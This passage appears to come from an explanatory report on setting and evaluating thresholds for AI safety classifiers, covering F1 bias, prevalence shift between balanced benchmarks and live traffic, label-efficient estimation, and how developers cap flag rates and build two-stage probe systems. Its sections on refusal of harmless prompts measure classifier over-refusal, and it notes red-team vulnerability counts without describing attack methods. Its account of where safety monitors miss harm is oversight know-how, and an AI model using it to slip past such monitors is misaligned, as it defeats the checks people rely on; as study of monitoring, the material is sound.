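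We can estimate which threshold training on mini-batch F1 favours. Suppose a mini-batch has no other false alarms, and consider one message with probability q of being harmful. If it is harmful, it is almost certainly the only harmful message there, and flagging it raises F1 from 0 to 1. If it is harmless, flagging it lowers F1 only when the classifier has caught another harmful message in the mini-batch, which has a probability of at most 0.0063. F1 then falls from 1 to 2/3. Flagging therefore raises expected F1 whenever q is above about 0.0063/3, or 0.002. Training on mini-batch F1 would thus favour flagging messages that are 99.7% likely to be harmless, whereas the right threshold is 0.3 if the best F1 over all traffic is 0.6.

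The threshold also depends on how the loss defines F1 for a mini-batch with no harmful messages and no flags. If F1 is set to 1 for these batches, a false alarm nearly always lowers it from 1 to 0, and the favoured threshold is about 0.5. This small detail in the code can therefore move the threshold from 0.002 to 0.5, and neither value depends on how good the classifier is.

### Correcting the gradient

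Larger mini-batches reduce the bias. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) proved in *B2P-Corr* that, for two correlation metrics, the bias is inversely proportional to mini-batch size, so doubling the size roughly halves the bias. I expect something similar for F1 once mini-batches usually contain several harmful messages. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a mini-batch needs 100,000 messages to contain ten harmful ones on average, which is impractical for a large model.

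Kar and colleagues analysed this trade-off for surrogates like Joachims's. Their one-pass method reads the data in mini-batches, takes one step on each, and averages the resulting models. Larger mini-batches represent the full data better but allow fewer steps. For the metrics where they give a rate, the best compromise is a mini-batch of about √n messages, where n is the number of messages in the training data. With a million training messages, each mini-batch would hold about 1,000. If 1 in 10,000 messages were harmful, about nine in ten of those mini-batches would contain no harmful messages.

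Their two-pass method deals with rare classes more directly. The first pass stores examples of the rare class in memory. The second goes through the common class in mini-batches and combines each mini-batch with the stored examples, so that every step includes both classes. On data from a breast cancer detection challenge, the method raised one ranking measure from 68.2% to 69.6% but lowered another from 42.7% to 38.7%.

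Balancing the classes creates a further problem for F1, because F1 depends on prevalence. The classifier from the start, which catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 2.4% of harmless ones, has an F1 of 0.53 at a prevalence of 2%. In mini-batches that are half harmful, the same classifier has an F1 of 0.88. To correct for this, the developer would have to count each harmless message 49 times. The false alarm count would then be very noisy, because a mini-batch with 32 harmless messages would contain less than one false alarm on average, and each one would count as 49.

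A neater solution uses the gradient of soft F1, in which the push on each message depends on the rest of the data only through F and D. The developer can keep running estimates of both over many mini-batches and treat them as constants when computing each gradient. If the estimates are accurate, the average gradient is correct. Mini-batches with no harmful messages also become useful, because each harmless message in them now gets a downward push proportional to the overall F1 instead of none.

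Yan and colleagues developed this idea for correlation metrics. In a synthetic test with mini-batches of four, running estimates cut the relative bias of the gradient from 0.98 to 0.08, with almost no extra computation. The method also improved correlations on predicting video quality, gene activity and emotional responses to videos. For video quality with mini-batches of two, the correlation rose from 0.865 to 0.895, though the spread in each figure was almost as large as the gain. These tasks all involve predicting a number, so the results don't show how well running estimates would work for F1 or other classification metrics.

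Li and Wu propose storing the model's most recent output for every training example. At each step, the algorithm refreshes the outputs for the current mini-batch and uses the stored ones for everything else. For soft F1, this would require storing only one score per message, and the algorithm would update the totals by subtracting the old scores and adding the new ones. The stored scores become slightly out of date whenever the model changes, but Li and Wu prove that the method still converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the model is flexible enough to adjust its outputs on all the training examples independently. Their theory covers smooth objectives in general, so it could apply to soft F1 but not to F1 itself. The earlier method they discuss as a special case is for spectral embedding, which maps data points to a simpler space and doesn't classify them.

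Yan and colleagues also mention primal-dual methods, which other researchers have used for F1 and similar ratios. These methods treat global quantities as extra variables and alternate between updating them and updating the model. For F1, a natural extra variable is the target t. The algorithm would take a few steps to reduce the penalty for errors at the current t, then move t towards the F1 achieved so far. This resembles the iteration on Batch A, except that the model changes between rounds.

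### Is direct training worth the trouble?

Puthiya Parambath and colleagues compared all three approaches on several datasets, two of which consist of text. RCV1 contains news stories in 101 categories, the rarest covering only 0.008% of stories, and Siam contains aviation safety reports in 22 categories. The figures are macro F1, in per cent.

| Training method | Threshold | RCV1 | Siam |
|---|---|---|---|
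| Logistic regression | Default | 40.9 | 44.7 |
| Logistic regression | Tuned | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| Logistic regression with error costs | Tuned | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Support vector machine | Tuned | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Support vector machine with error costs | Tuned | 54.5 | 53.4 |
| Joachims's method, trained on F1 | Default | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| Joachims's method, trained on F1 | Tuned | 52.8 | 52.8 |

Tuning the threshold made by far the biggest difference. It added 12 points to logistic regression on RCV1, and error costs then added only 0.4. Joachims's method also needed tuning, even though it had trained on F1. With a tuned threshold, it was slightly worse than an ordinary support vector machine on RCV1 and slightly better on Siam.

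Error costs sometimes helped more than tuning the threshold. On Scene, a small dataset with six categories, a non-linear support vector machine scored 68.3% with a tuned threshold and 70.5% with error costs and no tuning. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues recommend support vector machines with error costs when performance is the priority. They consider logistic regression with a tuned threshold a reasonable choice when computation is limited.

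Kar and colleagues found that their one-pass method was much faster than the older algorithm for training on Joachims's surrogate. On the breast cancer data, where 0.61% of examples were positive, it reached an F1 of 35.9% within 12 seconds, while the older algorithm had reached 35.3% after 150 seconds. They didn't compare either method with ordinary training followed by tuning the threshold, so the experiment doesn't show that training on F1 was worthwhile.

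These experiments used much simpler models than today's safety classifiers, and I'm unsure how far the results carry over. A large neural network can represent complicated probabilities, which favours the two-step method, and it has to train on mini-batches, which makes direct training on F1 harder. I would start by training with log loss and tuning the threshold. If the classifier ranked messages badly near that threshold, I would try weighting false positives and false negatives differently during training.

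A developer who tries training on F1 should compare the result with an ordinary classifier whose threshold has also been tuned. On RCV1, Joachims's method beat logistic regression by 3.1 points when both used their default thresholds, but trailed it by 0.1 when both thresholds were tuned.

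## Why does an F1 measured on a test set mislead about live traffic?

Developers need labelled messages to tune a threshold, and the test sets they assemble usually have a far higher proportion of harmful messages than live traffic. F1 depends on this proportion, called prevalence, so it can drop sharply between the test set and production even if the classifier behaves the same in both.

On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 450 harmful messages, misses 50 and raises 5 false alarms, so its F1 is 900/955, or 0.942. If the same classifier handles a million live messages, 100 of them harmful, it catches 90, misses 10 and raises 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is then 90/10,089, or 0.9%, and its F1 is 180/10,189, or 0.018.

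For a recall r, a false positive rate f and a prevalence p, the general formula is

$$F1 = \frac{2pr}{pr + (1-p)f + p}$$

| Prevalence | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.942 |
| 10% | 90.9% | 0.905 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.623 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.151 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.018 |

As harmful messages become a smaller share of traffic, F1 barely changes at first. It drops sharply once that share falls to about the false positive rate, because false alarms then start to outnumber the harmful messages caught.

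A developer who knows the recall and the false positive rate can work out F1 at any prevalence, but the balanced F1 alone isn't enough. A classifier with a recall of 89.1% and no false alarms also scores 0.942 on the balanced set, and it would keep that score in live traffic. A classifier with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 12.2% has the same balanced F1, but its F1 on the million live messages would be 0.0016.

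### The threshold doesn't carry over either

Suppose the best F1 that any threshold achieved on the balanced set was 0.942. If the scores are calibrated there, the best threshold is half of that, 0.471. But a score of 0.471 means a 47.1% chance of harm in a set where half the messages are harmful. In live traffic, where that share is different, the same score corresponds to a different chance of harm.

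Lipton and colleagues write the odds of harm at a given score as the product of two factors. One is the odds for a random message, p / (1 − p). The other is how much more common the score is among harmful messages than among harmless ones. If only the mix of traffic changes, the second factor stays the same, and the developer can correct the odds for the new prevalence:

$$\text{live odds} = \text{test odds} \times \frac{p_{\text{live}}/(1-p_{\text{live}})}{p_{\text{test}}/(1-p_{\text{test}})}$$

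A score of 0.471 corresponds to odds of harm of 0.891 in the balanced set. The odds that a random message is harmful are 1 in that set and 1/9,999 in live traffic, so the same score in live traffic means odds of 0.891/9,999, or about a 1 in 11,000 chance of harm.

This is lower than the 1 in 10,000 chance for a message picked at random, so the classifier would flag messages whose scores are weak evidence that they are harmless. The same can happen with other numbers, because the threshold that maximises F1 is never above 0.5, and on a balanced set any score below 0.5 is evidence that the message is harmless.

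A much higher threshold would do better in production. Suppose that at this threshold the same classifier catches 60% of harmful messages and flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. In the million live messages, it would produce 60 true positives and 10 false alarms.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1, balanced set | F1, live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 1% | 0.942 | 0.018 |
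| Higher | 60% | 0.001% | 0.750 | 0.706 |

If 0.706 is the best F1 possible on live traffic, the right threshold is half that, a live probability of 0.353. Reversing the odds correction converts this to a balanced-set score of 0.9998. Small errors matter a great deal this close to 1, since a score of 0.9998 corresponds to a 33% chance of harm in live traffic and 0.998 to only 5%. Correcting for the change in prevalence means adding a constant to the log-odds (here −9.21), which temperature scaling can't do because it only divides them by a constant.

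The balanced set also contains too few harmless messages to find the higher threshold. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly produce no false alarms on 500 harmless messages. But zero false alarms out of 500 is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms in a million messages.

All of this assumes that harmful and harmless test messages each have the same spread of scores as their live counterparts. Test designers often break this assumption on purpose. They include harmless prompts that mention bombs or poisons because classifiers tend to misclassify them, but such prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, where people ask for things like recipes and code.

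### What a balanced benchmark can tell a developer

Hu's Safety-Flag is a current example of a balanced benchmark. It combines about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half harmless, and each model decides whether to flag each item. The items include jailbreak attempts, toxic statements about groups, descriptions of immoral acts and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Hu tested six general-purpose language models, four dedicated safety classifiers and three other models for reference.

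Hu balanced the classes because a benchmark with only harmful items rewards a model that flags everything. When half the items are harmful, such a model has an accuracy of only 50%, but its F1 is still 0.667. Hu reports "macro-F1" instead, which here means the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. The table below gives ordinary F1 for the harmful class, calculated from Hu's average error rates, and what it would be at a prevalence of 1% if those rates stayed the same.

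| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.7% | 18.6% | 0.870 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% | 0.842 | 0.064 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 24.9% | 5.7% | 0.831 | 0.203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% | 0.666 | 0.021 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% | 0.590 | 0.082 |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.020 |

OLMo has a lower F1 than flagging everything on the balanced set, but it beats Gemma at a prevalence of 1%. At that prevalence, Qwen2.5-32B drops from first place to second, behind gpt-4.1-mini, which misses a quarter of the harmful items but raises far fewer false alarms. So both the F1 values and the F1 ranking from a balanced benchmark can be wrong for live traffic.

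The two error rates are more useful than F1 because they don't depend on how many items of each class Hu included. They show that Llama flags almost everything and that OLMo lets most harm through. Hu also uses them to estimate a weighted sum of false alarms and misses per message at different prevalences, with a chosen weight for each error. When both errors have the same weight, OLMo has the lowest sum of the general-purpose models at a prevalence of 5% or less. But at 1%, OLMo's sum is 0.102, while switching moderation off would give 0.010.

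The dedicated classifiers all had lower false alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 32.9%, on a version of the benchmark without the immoral acts. But two of them missed much of the harmful content, with miss rates of 34.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 50.2% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's own policy covers only four types of harm, so part of its miss rate comes from a difference in what counts as harmful. A developer whose policy matches ShieldGemma's would see fewer misses.

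Calibration error also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items. Llama's was 0.368 over all items, but 0.030 on harmful ones and 0.730 on harmless ones, so it would rise to about 0.72 in traffic that is 99% harmless. OLMo's was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones, so in the same traffic its overall error would fall from 0.127 to about 0.06. Hu concludes that a developer can get calibrated thresholds by fitting one temperature on held-out data, but this works only if those data have the same share of harmful items as live traffic, or if the developer corrects the odds afterwards.

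The benchmark is also too small to measure the false positive rates that matter for blocking. With about 700 harmless items, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.14%, nearly three times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' production system flags. The benchmark can still compare models whose false positive rates run from 6% to 85%, but those rates are too high for any of the models to be used to refuse requests automatically.

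Even the large differences partly reflect how Hu asked the question. In a check on four models and three of the benchmarks, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "don't flag" changed a model's errors from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse, in 4 of 12 cases. All four cases involved Gemma or OLMo.

### How large a sample would be enough?

A random sample of live traffic has the right prevalence, but it may contain too few harmful messages to give a reliable F1. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a labeled sample of 10,000 messages contains one harmful message on average, and F1 then depends almost entirely on whether the classifier caught it.

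Choosing a threshold on such a sample is riskier still, because the best score may be a fluke. Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse", after the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to be whoever overestimated the prize most. In their example of a classifier whose scores are pure noise, flagging everything has an F1 of about 2p / (1 + p). If the top-scoring message in a sample of n happens to be harmful, about pn others are harmful too, so flagging it alone gives an F1 of 2 / (2 + pn). This beats flagging everything when

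$$\frac{2}{2 + pn} > \frac{2p}{1+p} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n < \frac{1-p}{p^2}$$

At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the probability that this fluke leads to the wrong threshold doesn't shrink as the sample grows, up to a limit of about 100 million messages. If the threshold is chosen by accuracy instead, the probability of choosing the wrong one falls exponentially with the sample size at any prevalence.

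A search for the best F1 tries every cut-off, so many cut-offs have a chance to beat the true optimum by luck, even though the top message is harmful in only one in 10,000 samples. Suppose a sample of a million messages contains 100 harmful ones. Flagging everything, which is the true optimum here, gives an F1 of 0.0002. Flagging any number of top messages up to 9,900 gives a higher F1 if at least one of them is harmful, and the chance of that for the top 9,900 is 63%. So in most samples, the search finds a rule that flags less than 1% of messages and looks better than the true optimum.

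The F1 measured for such a rule does not predict its F1 on live traffic. If the highest-scoring message in the test sample is harmful, flagging it alone gives an F1 of 0.0198 on that sample. Flagging only the highest-scoring of the next million messages would give an average F1 of about 0.000002.

This affects a good classifier much less, because most of its top-scoring messages are harmful. The result matters most for a weak classifier in a rare category, where a smaller sample may give the developer a threshold that flags almost nothing and a large enough one gives a threshold that flags everything.

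The worst-case bound by Ye and colleagues requires about 98 million messages to guarantee F1 to within 0.1 at a prevalence of 1%, and far more when harm is rarer. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, it applies only to samples of at least about 3.8 billion messages. Up to about 24 billion, it allows an error of 1 or more, so it is uninformative, because F1 is always between 0 and 1. If the developer also uses the sample to choose the threshold, the corresponding bound applies only from about 51 billion messages.

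These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. The proof uses an inequality that ignores how rare an event is, so it allows for as much random variation in the count of a 1-in-10,000 event as in the count of heads in coin tosses. In practice, the accuracy of a measured F1 depends mainly on the number of harmful messages in the sample, and about 50 were enough for the earlier classifier with precision and recall of 0.7. If 1 in 10,000 messages is harmful, a random sample needs about 500,000 messages to contain 50 harmful ones. That is far fewer than 24 billion, though few teams can label that many by hand.

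### Averages, waves of abuse and best results

Even with enough labels, a developer who reports a weekly F1 by averaging the daily figures introduces a further error. Suppose a classifier never raises a false alarm and catches each harmful message with a probability of 50%, and every day has two harmful messages. It catches neither on a quarter of days, for an F1 of 0, one on half of days, for an F1 of 0.667, and both on the remaining quarter, for an F1 of 1. The average daily F1 is 0.583. Pooling the counts over many days gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667.

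The average is too low because F1 rises steeply when there are few true positives and then levels off, so catching one message fewer than expected lowers F1 more than catching one more raises it. Some software instead leaves out days when the classifier flags nothing, since precision is undefined then. The average over the other days is 0.778, which is too high.

Forman and Scholz found both errors when they simulated a common test procedure, in which researchers split their data into ten parts and test on each part in turn. They repeated the simulation a million times with a classifier whose true F1 was 80%. Counting an undefined F1 as zero biased the average downwards and skipping it biased the average upwards, especially when the class of interest was rare. Pooling the counts from all ten parts and computing F1 once was almost unbiased, and they recommend that everyone do this. One version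 of WEKA, a machine learning toolkit, pooled the counts in one interface but averaged F1 in another.

Forman and Scholz also warn that averaging favours methods that flag too much. A second classifier that each day catches both harmful messages and raises two false alarms has the same pooled F1 as the classifier above, 0.667. But its average daily F1 is also 0.667, compared with 0.583 for the first. A team choosing by average daily F1 would pick the second classifier, even though it bothers more users.

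Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving each part of a test set the same share of harmful examples, but they can't control the share in each day's live traffic. If 20 harmful messages fall at random over a week, there is about a 30% chance that at least one day has none, and that day's F1 depends on the convention for 0/0.

Pooling doesn't help when prevalence changes. If a wave of abuse raises prevalence from 0.1% to 1%, the F1 of the classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate rises from 0.151 to 0.623. A chart of weekly F1 would show a sharp rise in the week of the attack and a sharp fall when it ended, even though the classifier hadn't changed. A team that tracked recall and the false positive rate separately would see no change in either.

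Finally, developers sometimes quote the best F1 found on the test set itself, which can overstate how well the classifier will do on live traffic. In Batch A, which has ten messages, the best choice from the scores alone is to flag the top three, with an expected F1 of 0.758. If a developer labels the ten messages, tries every threshold and reports the highest F1, the reported figure will average 0.889. The gap shrinks as a test set gets more harmful messages, and it disappears if the developer chooses the threshold on one labelled set and reports F1 on another.

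### Estimating F1 from fewer labels

Random sampling wastes most labels on harmless messages that the classifier correctly passed, and those don't enter F1. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer (2010), in *Active Estimation of F-Measures*, therefore proposed to sample some messages more heavily than others and correct for it afterwards. Each labelled message gets a weight wᵢ inversely proportional to its chance of selection. With sᵢ equal to 1 for a flagged message and yᵢ equal to 1 for a harmful one, the estimate is

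$$\hat{F1} = \frac{2\sum_i w_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i s_i + \sum_i w_i y_i}$$

Each sampled message that had a 1 in 200 chance of selection counts as 200 messages in the F1 estimate. The estimate approaches the true F1 as labels accumulate, provided that every message that could affect F1 has some chance of selection. The sampling rates affect how quickly this happens.

Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, derives the best rates. One extra true positive moves F1 in proportion to 1 − F, where F is the current F1. One extra false positive or false negative moves it in proportion to F/2, and one extra true negative doesn't move it at all. The best sampling rate is the root mean square of the possible effects. For a message with probability s of being harmful, it is proportional to

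$$\sqrt{s(1-F)^2 + (1-s)F^2/4}\ \text{ if flagged,} \qquad \frac{F}{2}\sqrt{s}\ \text{ if passed.}$$

The number of labels per message scales with the square root of the harm rate, so a group of passed messages in which harm is 100 times rarer still gets a tenth as many labels per message.

If the developer applies the higher threshold to the million live messages from before, 70 get a flag and F1 is 0.706. The lower threshold divides the remaining messages into two groups.

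| Group | Messages | Harmful | Share of labels under the best rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold (flagged) | 70 | 60 | 2% |
| Between the thresholds (passed) | 10,019 | 30 | 15% |
| Below the lower threshold (passed) | 989,911 | 10 | 84% |

Most labels go to the bottom group even though it contains only a tenth of the harm. The ten harmful messages in that group are a quarter of everything the classifier misses, and only a large sample can show whether there are ten of them or a hundred. The next table gives the approximate number of labels needed for a standard error of 0.05 on a large volume of traffic in these proportions. It assumes the developer already knows how common harm is in each group, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

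| Measure | Random sampling | Best rates for that measure |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 700,000 | 50 |
| F1 | 630,000 | 97,000 |
| Recall | 960,000 | 200,000 |

Precision takes few labels to estimate because it depends only on flagged messages, and the developer can label a sample of those. Recall takes more because it also depends on the harmful messages the classifier passed, which someone has to find among everything else it passed. F1 is easier to estimate than recall only because it is partly based on precision. A developer can reuse one set of labels for all three measures, as *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) points out, but sampling rates chosen for one measure aren't the best for the others.

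The rate of harm in each group is unknown before labelling, so Sawade substitutes the classifier's own probabilities. If the classifier is overconfident, this approach will rarely select the harmful messages it scores close to 0. *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) addresses this with a method that groups items by score, updates its estimate of each group's positive rate after every label, and adjusts the sampling rates to match. The method also draws a small fraction of items completely at random (one in a thousand in the experiments), so that every item can be selected.

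They tested it on entity resolution, the task of deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. True matches can be as rare as 1 in 3,000 pairs. The method needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to reach the same accuracy. Random sampling often gave no estimate until many pairs had been labeled, because F1 is undefined until the sample contains a match or a predicted match. Splitting the pairs into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size was hardly better than random sampling. On a balanced dataset, all the methods did equally well.

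An 83% reduction in labels is similar to the reduction for F1 in the table, but it still leaves tens of thousands to collect. Suppose the developer can label only 5,000 messages. At the best sampling rates, about 4,190 of these come from the bottom group, where each labelled message represents 236. There is a 96% chance that none of them is harmful, in which case the developer will conclude that the group contains no harm and estimate F1 at about 0.75. In nearly all other cases, the labellers find exactly one harmful message, which counts as 236 misses and lowers the estimate to about 0.30. Even with well-chosen labels, the estimate will almost never match the true F1 of 0.706.

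Labelling mistakes make recall even harder to estimate. Only 1 in 99,000 messages in the bottom group is harmful. If labellers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless messages as harmful, the 4,190 labels will include about four such mistakes, which scale up to nearly 1,000 misses across the group. Estimated recall would then be about 6% instead of 60%. More labels wouldn't correct this, because the number of mistakes would grow in proportion. Someone has to recheck every message from the bottom group that a labeller marks as harmful, which here means about four messages.

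## How do AI developers set thresholds on live traffic?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, have each published a detailed account of how they decide what to flag. Anthropic capped the share of ordinary conversations that its classifiers flag, Google DeepMind minimised a weighted sum of error rates, and MagicSchool tried to increase the share of its flags that were correct. None of these accounts describes choosing a live threshold by F1 or recomputing it for each batch. Other developers may use F1 without saying so, since companies publish little about their thresholds. Academic researchers do use F1, but on labelled prompts.

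### Choosing the best F1 on labelled prompts

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, built a classifier that uses a chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. For each of nine chatbots, they chose the threshold with the highest F-beta on labelled validation prompts. They set β to 0.2, which favours precision, to avoid excessive refusals. With calibrated scores, the threshold could be as high as 1/1.04, or about 0.96, compared with at most 0.5 for F1.

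Even with β fixed at 0.2, false alarms count for more relative to misses as the classifier improves, whether or not the developer wants that. If we convert F-beta into weights on the two kinds of error, as with F1 earlier, a false alarm counts t / (1.04 − t) times as much as a miss, where t is the best achievable F-beta. That is about 6 times as much if t is 0.9 and 16 times if t is 0.98.

On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, AlignTree's precision was 99% for one of the Llama chatbots. It also caused almost no extra refusals on four sets of harmless questions about science and everyday reasoning. Protection varied much more across chatbots. The share of malware requests that succeeded fell from 91% to 4% for the smallest Qwen chatbot, but only from 31% to 29% for a mid-sized Gemma. A strict threshold may explain part of the difference, or the classifier may rank prompts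 badly for the Gemma. The thresholds are hard to reuse because the reported values conflict. For one Qwen chatbot, the threshold is 0.88 in the main text and 0.59 in the appendix.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied how changing a threshold affects users. They put Jev, the model whose probabilities Guo and colleagues found unreliable across benchmarks, in front of a small chatbot. Jev scored 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo. Jev's best F1 was 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60.

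When they counted refusals by the chatbot as well as by Jev, the best threshold was 0.74. They scored this whole system by averaging the F1 scores for harmful and safe prompts. The difference makes sense because the chatbot refused 193 of the harmful prompts on its own, so there was less to gain from Jev flagging them. Averaging the two F1 scores also gives false alarms more weight, because there were fewer safe prompts than harmful ones.

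Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that the threshold with the best F1 need not minimise harmful answers at an acceptable refusal rate. Their own counts show how little F1 can reveal about this choice:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused | F1 of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17 of 720 | 27 of 250 | 0.970 |
| 0.765 | 33 of 720 | 10 of 250 | 0.970 |

The two thresholds have the same F1 score to four decimal places, even though the lower one stops 16 more harmful answers and causes 17 more refusals of safe prompts.

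The scores are also high partly because 74% of the prompts were harmful, far more than in live traffic. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.852.

A developer could instead decide how many refusals of safe prompts are acceptable and pick the threshold that stops the most harm within that limit. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tried this with a limit of 10%. They chose a threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, where the system refused 14 of the 100 safe prompts. A system with a true refusal rate of 10% would refuse at least 14 out of 100 about one time in eight, so the excess could easily be chance, and 100 safe prompts are too few to enforce even a limit as loose as 10%.

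### Capping the flag rate

Almost all ordinary traffic is harmless, so a developer can limit false alarms without labelling anything. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds so that 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, would be refused.

The developer scores all the conversations in a sample, sorts them by score, and sets the threshold just below the lowest score in the top 0.1%. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, the classifier then flags 100. That count would typically vary by chance by about 10 from one sample to another, so a sample of this size already gives a fairly steady threshold.

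This resembles flagging the top k messages in a batch, but the developer does it once, on a reference batch, and then keeps the threshold fixed for live traffic.

The flag rate on live traffic can still differ from the target. Cunningham and colleagues report refusal rates on production traffic for four systems:

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Refusals per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
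| Previous generation, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 73 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 38 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 36 |
| Final system, two stages with a probe | 0.050% | 50 |

They used the 0.1% target for the first two systems and for the second stage of the third. Their account of the final system doesn't mention a WildChat target. All four rates are below 0.1%, perhaps because people discuss dangerous chemistry less often in Anthropic's products than in WildChat. In the two-stage system, the first stage also has to flag an exchange before the second can refuse it, which can only lower the rate. The first two systems have the same target and no such filter, yet their rates differ by almost a factor of two.

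The figure for the final system comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting what users see. The deployment ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. A developer can use such a trial to measure the live flag rate and adjust the threshold before the classifier causes any refusals.

### What a flag rate leaves out

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags in a million messages. It doesn't show how many of those flags are correct or how many harmful messages got through. Here are three invented million-message days, all with exactly 500 flags:

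| | Harmful messages | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 500 | 450 | 90% | 90% | 0.900 |
| Day 2 | 5,000 | 450 | 90% | 9% | 0.164 |
| Day 3 | 50 | 45 | 9% | 90% | 0.164 |

On day 2, the classifier misses 4,550 harmful messages. On day 3 it misses only 5, but 455 people with harmless requests get a refusal. (F1 can't tell these two days apart either.)

The flag rate limits how many false alarms there can be. A classifier that flags 500 messages can't have wrongly flagged more than 500, however common harmful messages are. Capping the flag rate is therefore a sensible way to protect ordinary users when the classifier blocks the messages it flags. The cap doesn't protect against missed harm, since a classifier that flags 500 messages at random also meets it.

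Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the figure also counts correct refusals. The rate on harmless queries would be close to 0.05% if most refusals were mistakes, but neither the summary nor the paper gives the number of mistaken refusals.

To learn about missed harm, Anthropic paid people to try to break each system and counted the serious vulnerabilities they found. Testers found about half as many per thousand attempts in the single classifier as in the previous generation (0.009 versus 0.019), and the new classifier also halved the refusal rate on production traffic. Changing the threshold alone can't normally reduce both kinds of error, so the new classifier was probably better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The evidence on missed harm is limited, though,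 because the testers found only 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older system and 2 in the newer one.

Setting every classifier to the same flag rate also makes comparisons fairer, because otherwise a classifier could look safer just by flagging more. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many of about 7,000 stored attempts to obtain dangerous information succeeded against each one.

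Two classifiers with the same overall flag rate can still differ in whose harmless requests they flag. In one comparison, a probe protected almost as well as a classifier that needs much more compute, at the same flag rate on WildChat, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Scientists make up a small part of general traffic, so a classifier could block their requests often and stay well under a 0.1% cap. To protect them, a developer would need a separate sample of scientific conversations with its own limit.

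### Why the first stage can have a looser threshold

In a two-stage system, the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags. A harmful exchange missed at the first stage is therefore never caught, while a false alarm there only uses a little more computation. The developer should therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all harm and use the second stage to filter out the false alarms.

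For the earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that the classifier flagged the vast majority of exchanges from their own past attack tests. This method needs examples of harm but no estimate of precision. That system sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the chatbot's activations as input. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of what it received. As a result, 500 out of a million exchanges ended in a refusal. If the probe had refused exchanges by itself at the same threshold, about 55,000 would have.

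F1 would be a poor guide for setting this first threshold. Suppose 100 of the million exchanges are harmful and the probe catches them all, with 55,000 flags in total. Its F1 is 200/55,100, or about 0.004. A much stricter threshold that flagged 100 exchanges, 50 of them harmful, would score 0.5, but the system would miss at least half of all harmful exchanges, however good the second stage was.

How loose the first threshold can be depends on how much computation the classifiers use. In the earlier system, the first classifier used about a third as much as the second. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, checking every exchange with the first uses an average of 0.333 units, and sending 10% of exchanges to the second adds 0.1. The first stage then accounts for 77% of the 0.433 total, the same figure that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending 20% to the second stage instead would raise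 the total by only 23%.

The probe adds almost no compute, because the chatbot computes the activations anyway. Nearly all the added compute therefore comes from the second stage, which receives 5.5% of traffic and uses 0.055 units. This is about an eighth of 0.433, which also matches the reported saving. But doubling the share sent to the second stage would now nearly double the total, so the first threshold in effect sets the computing budget.

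The final score for those exchanges combines the probe's log-odds, weighted 0.55, with the second classifier's, weighted 0.45. In an earlier test on stored exchanges, a similar combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone, apparently because the two made different mistakes.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage sorts by topic. A fast classifier picks out material related to biology, for example, and only this material goes to a classifier that needs more compute. This first stage will flag huge numbers of harmless biology questions, which is acceptable for the same reason.

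### Weighting the errors

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main family of models. The paper doesn't give the thresholds used on live traffic, but it explains in detail how the researchers chose thresholds during development.

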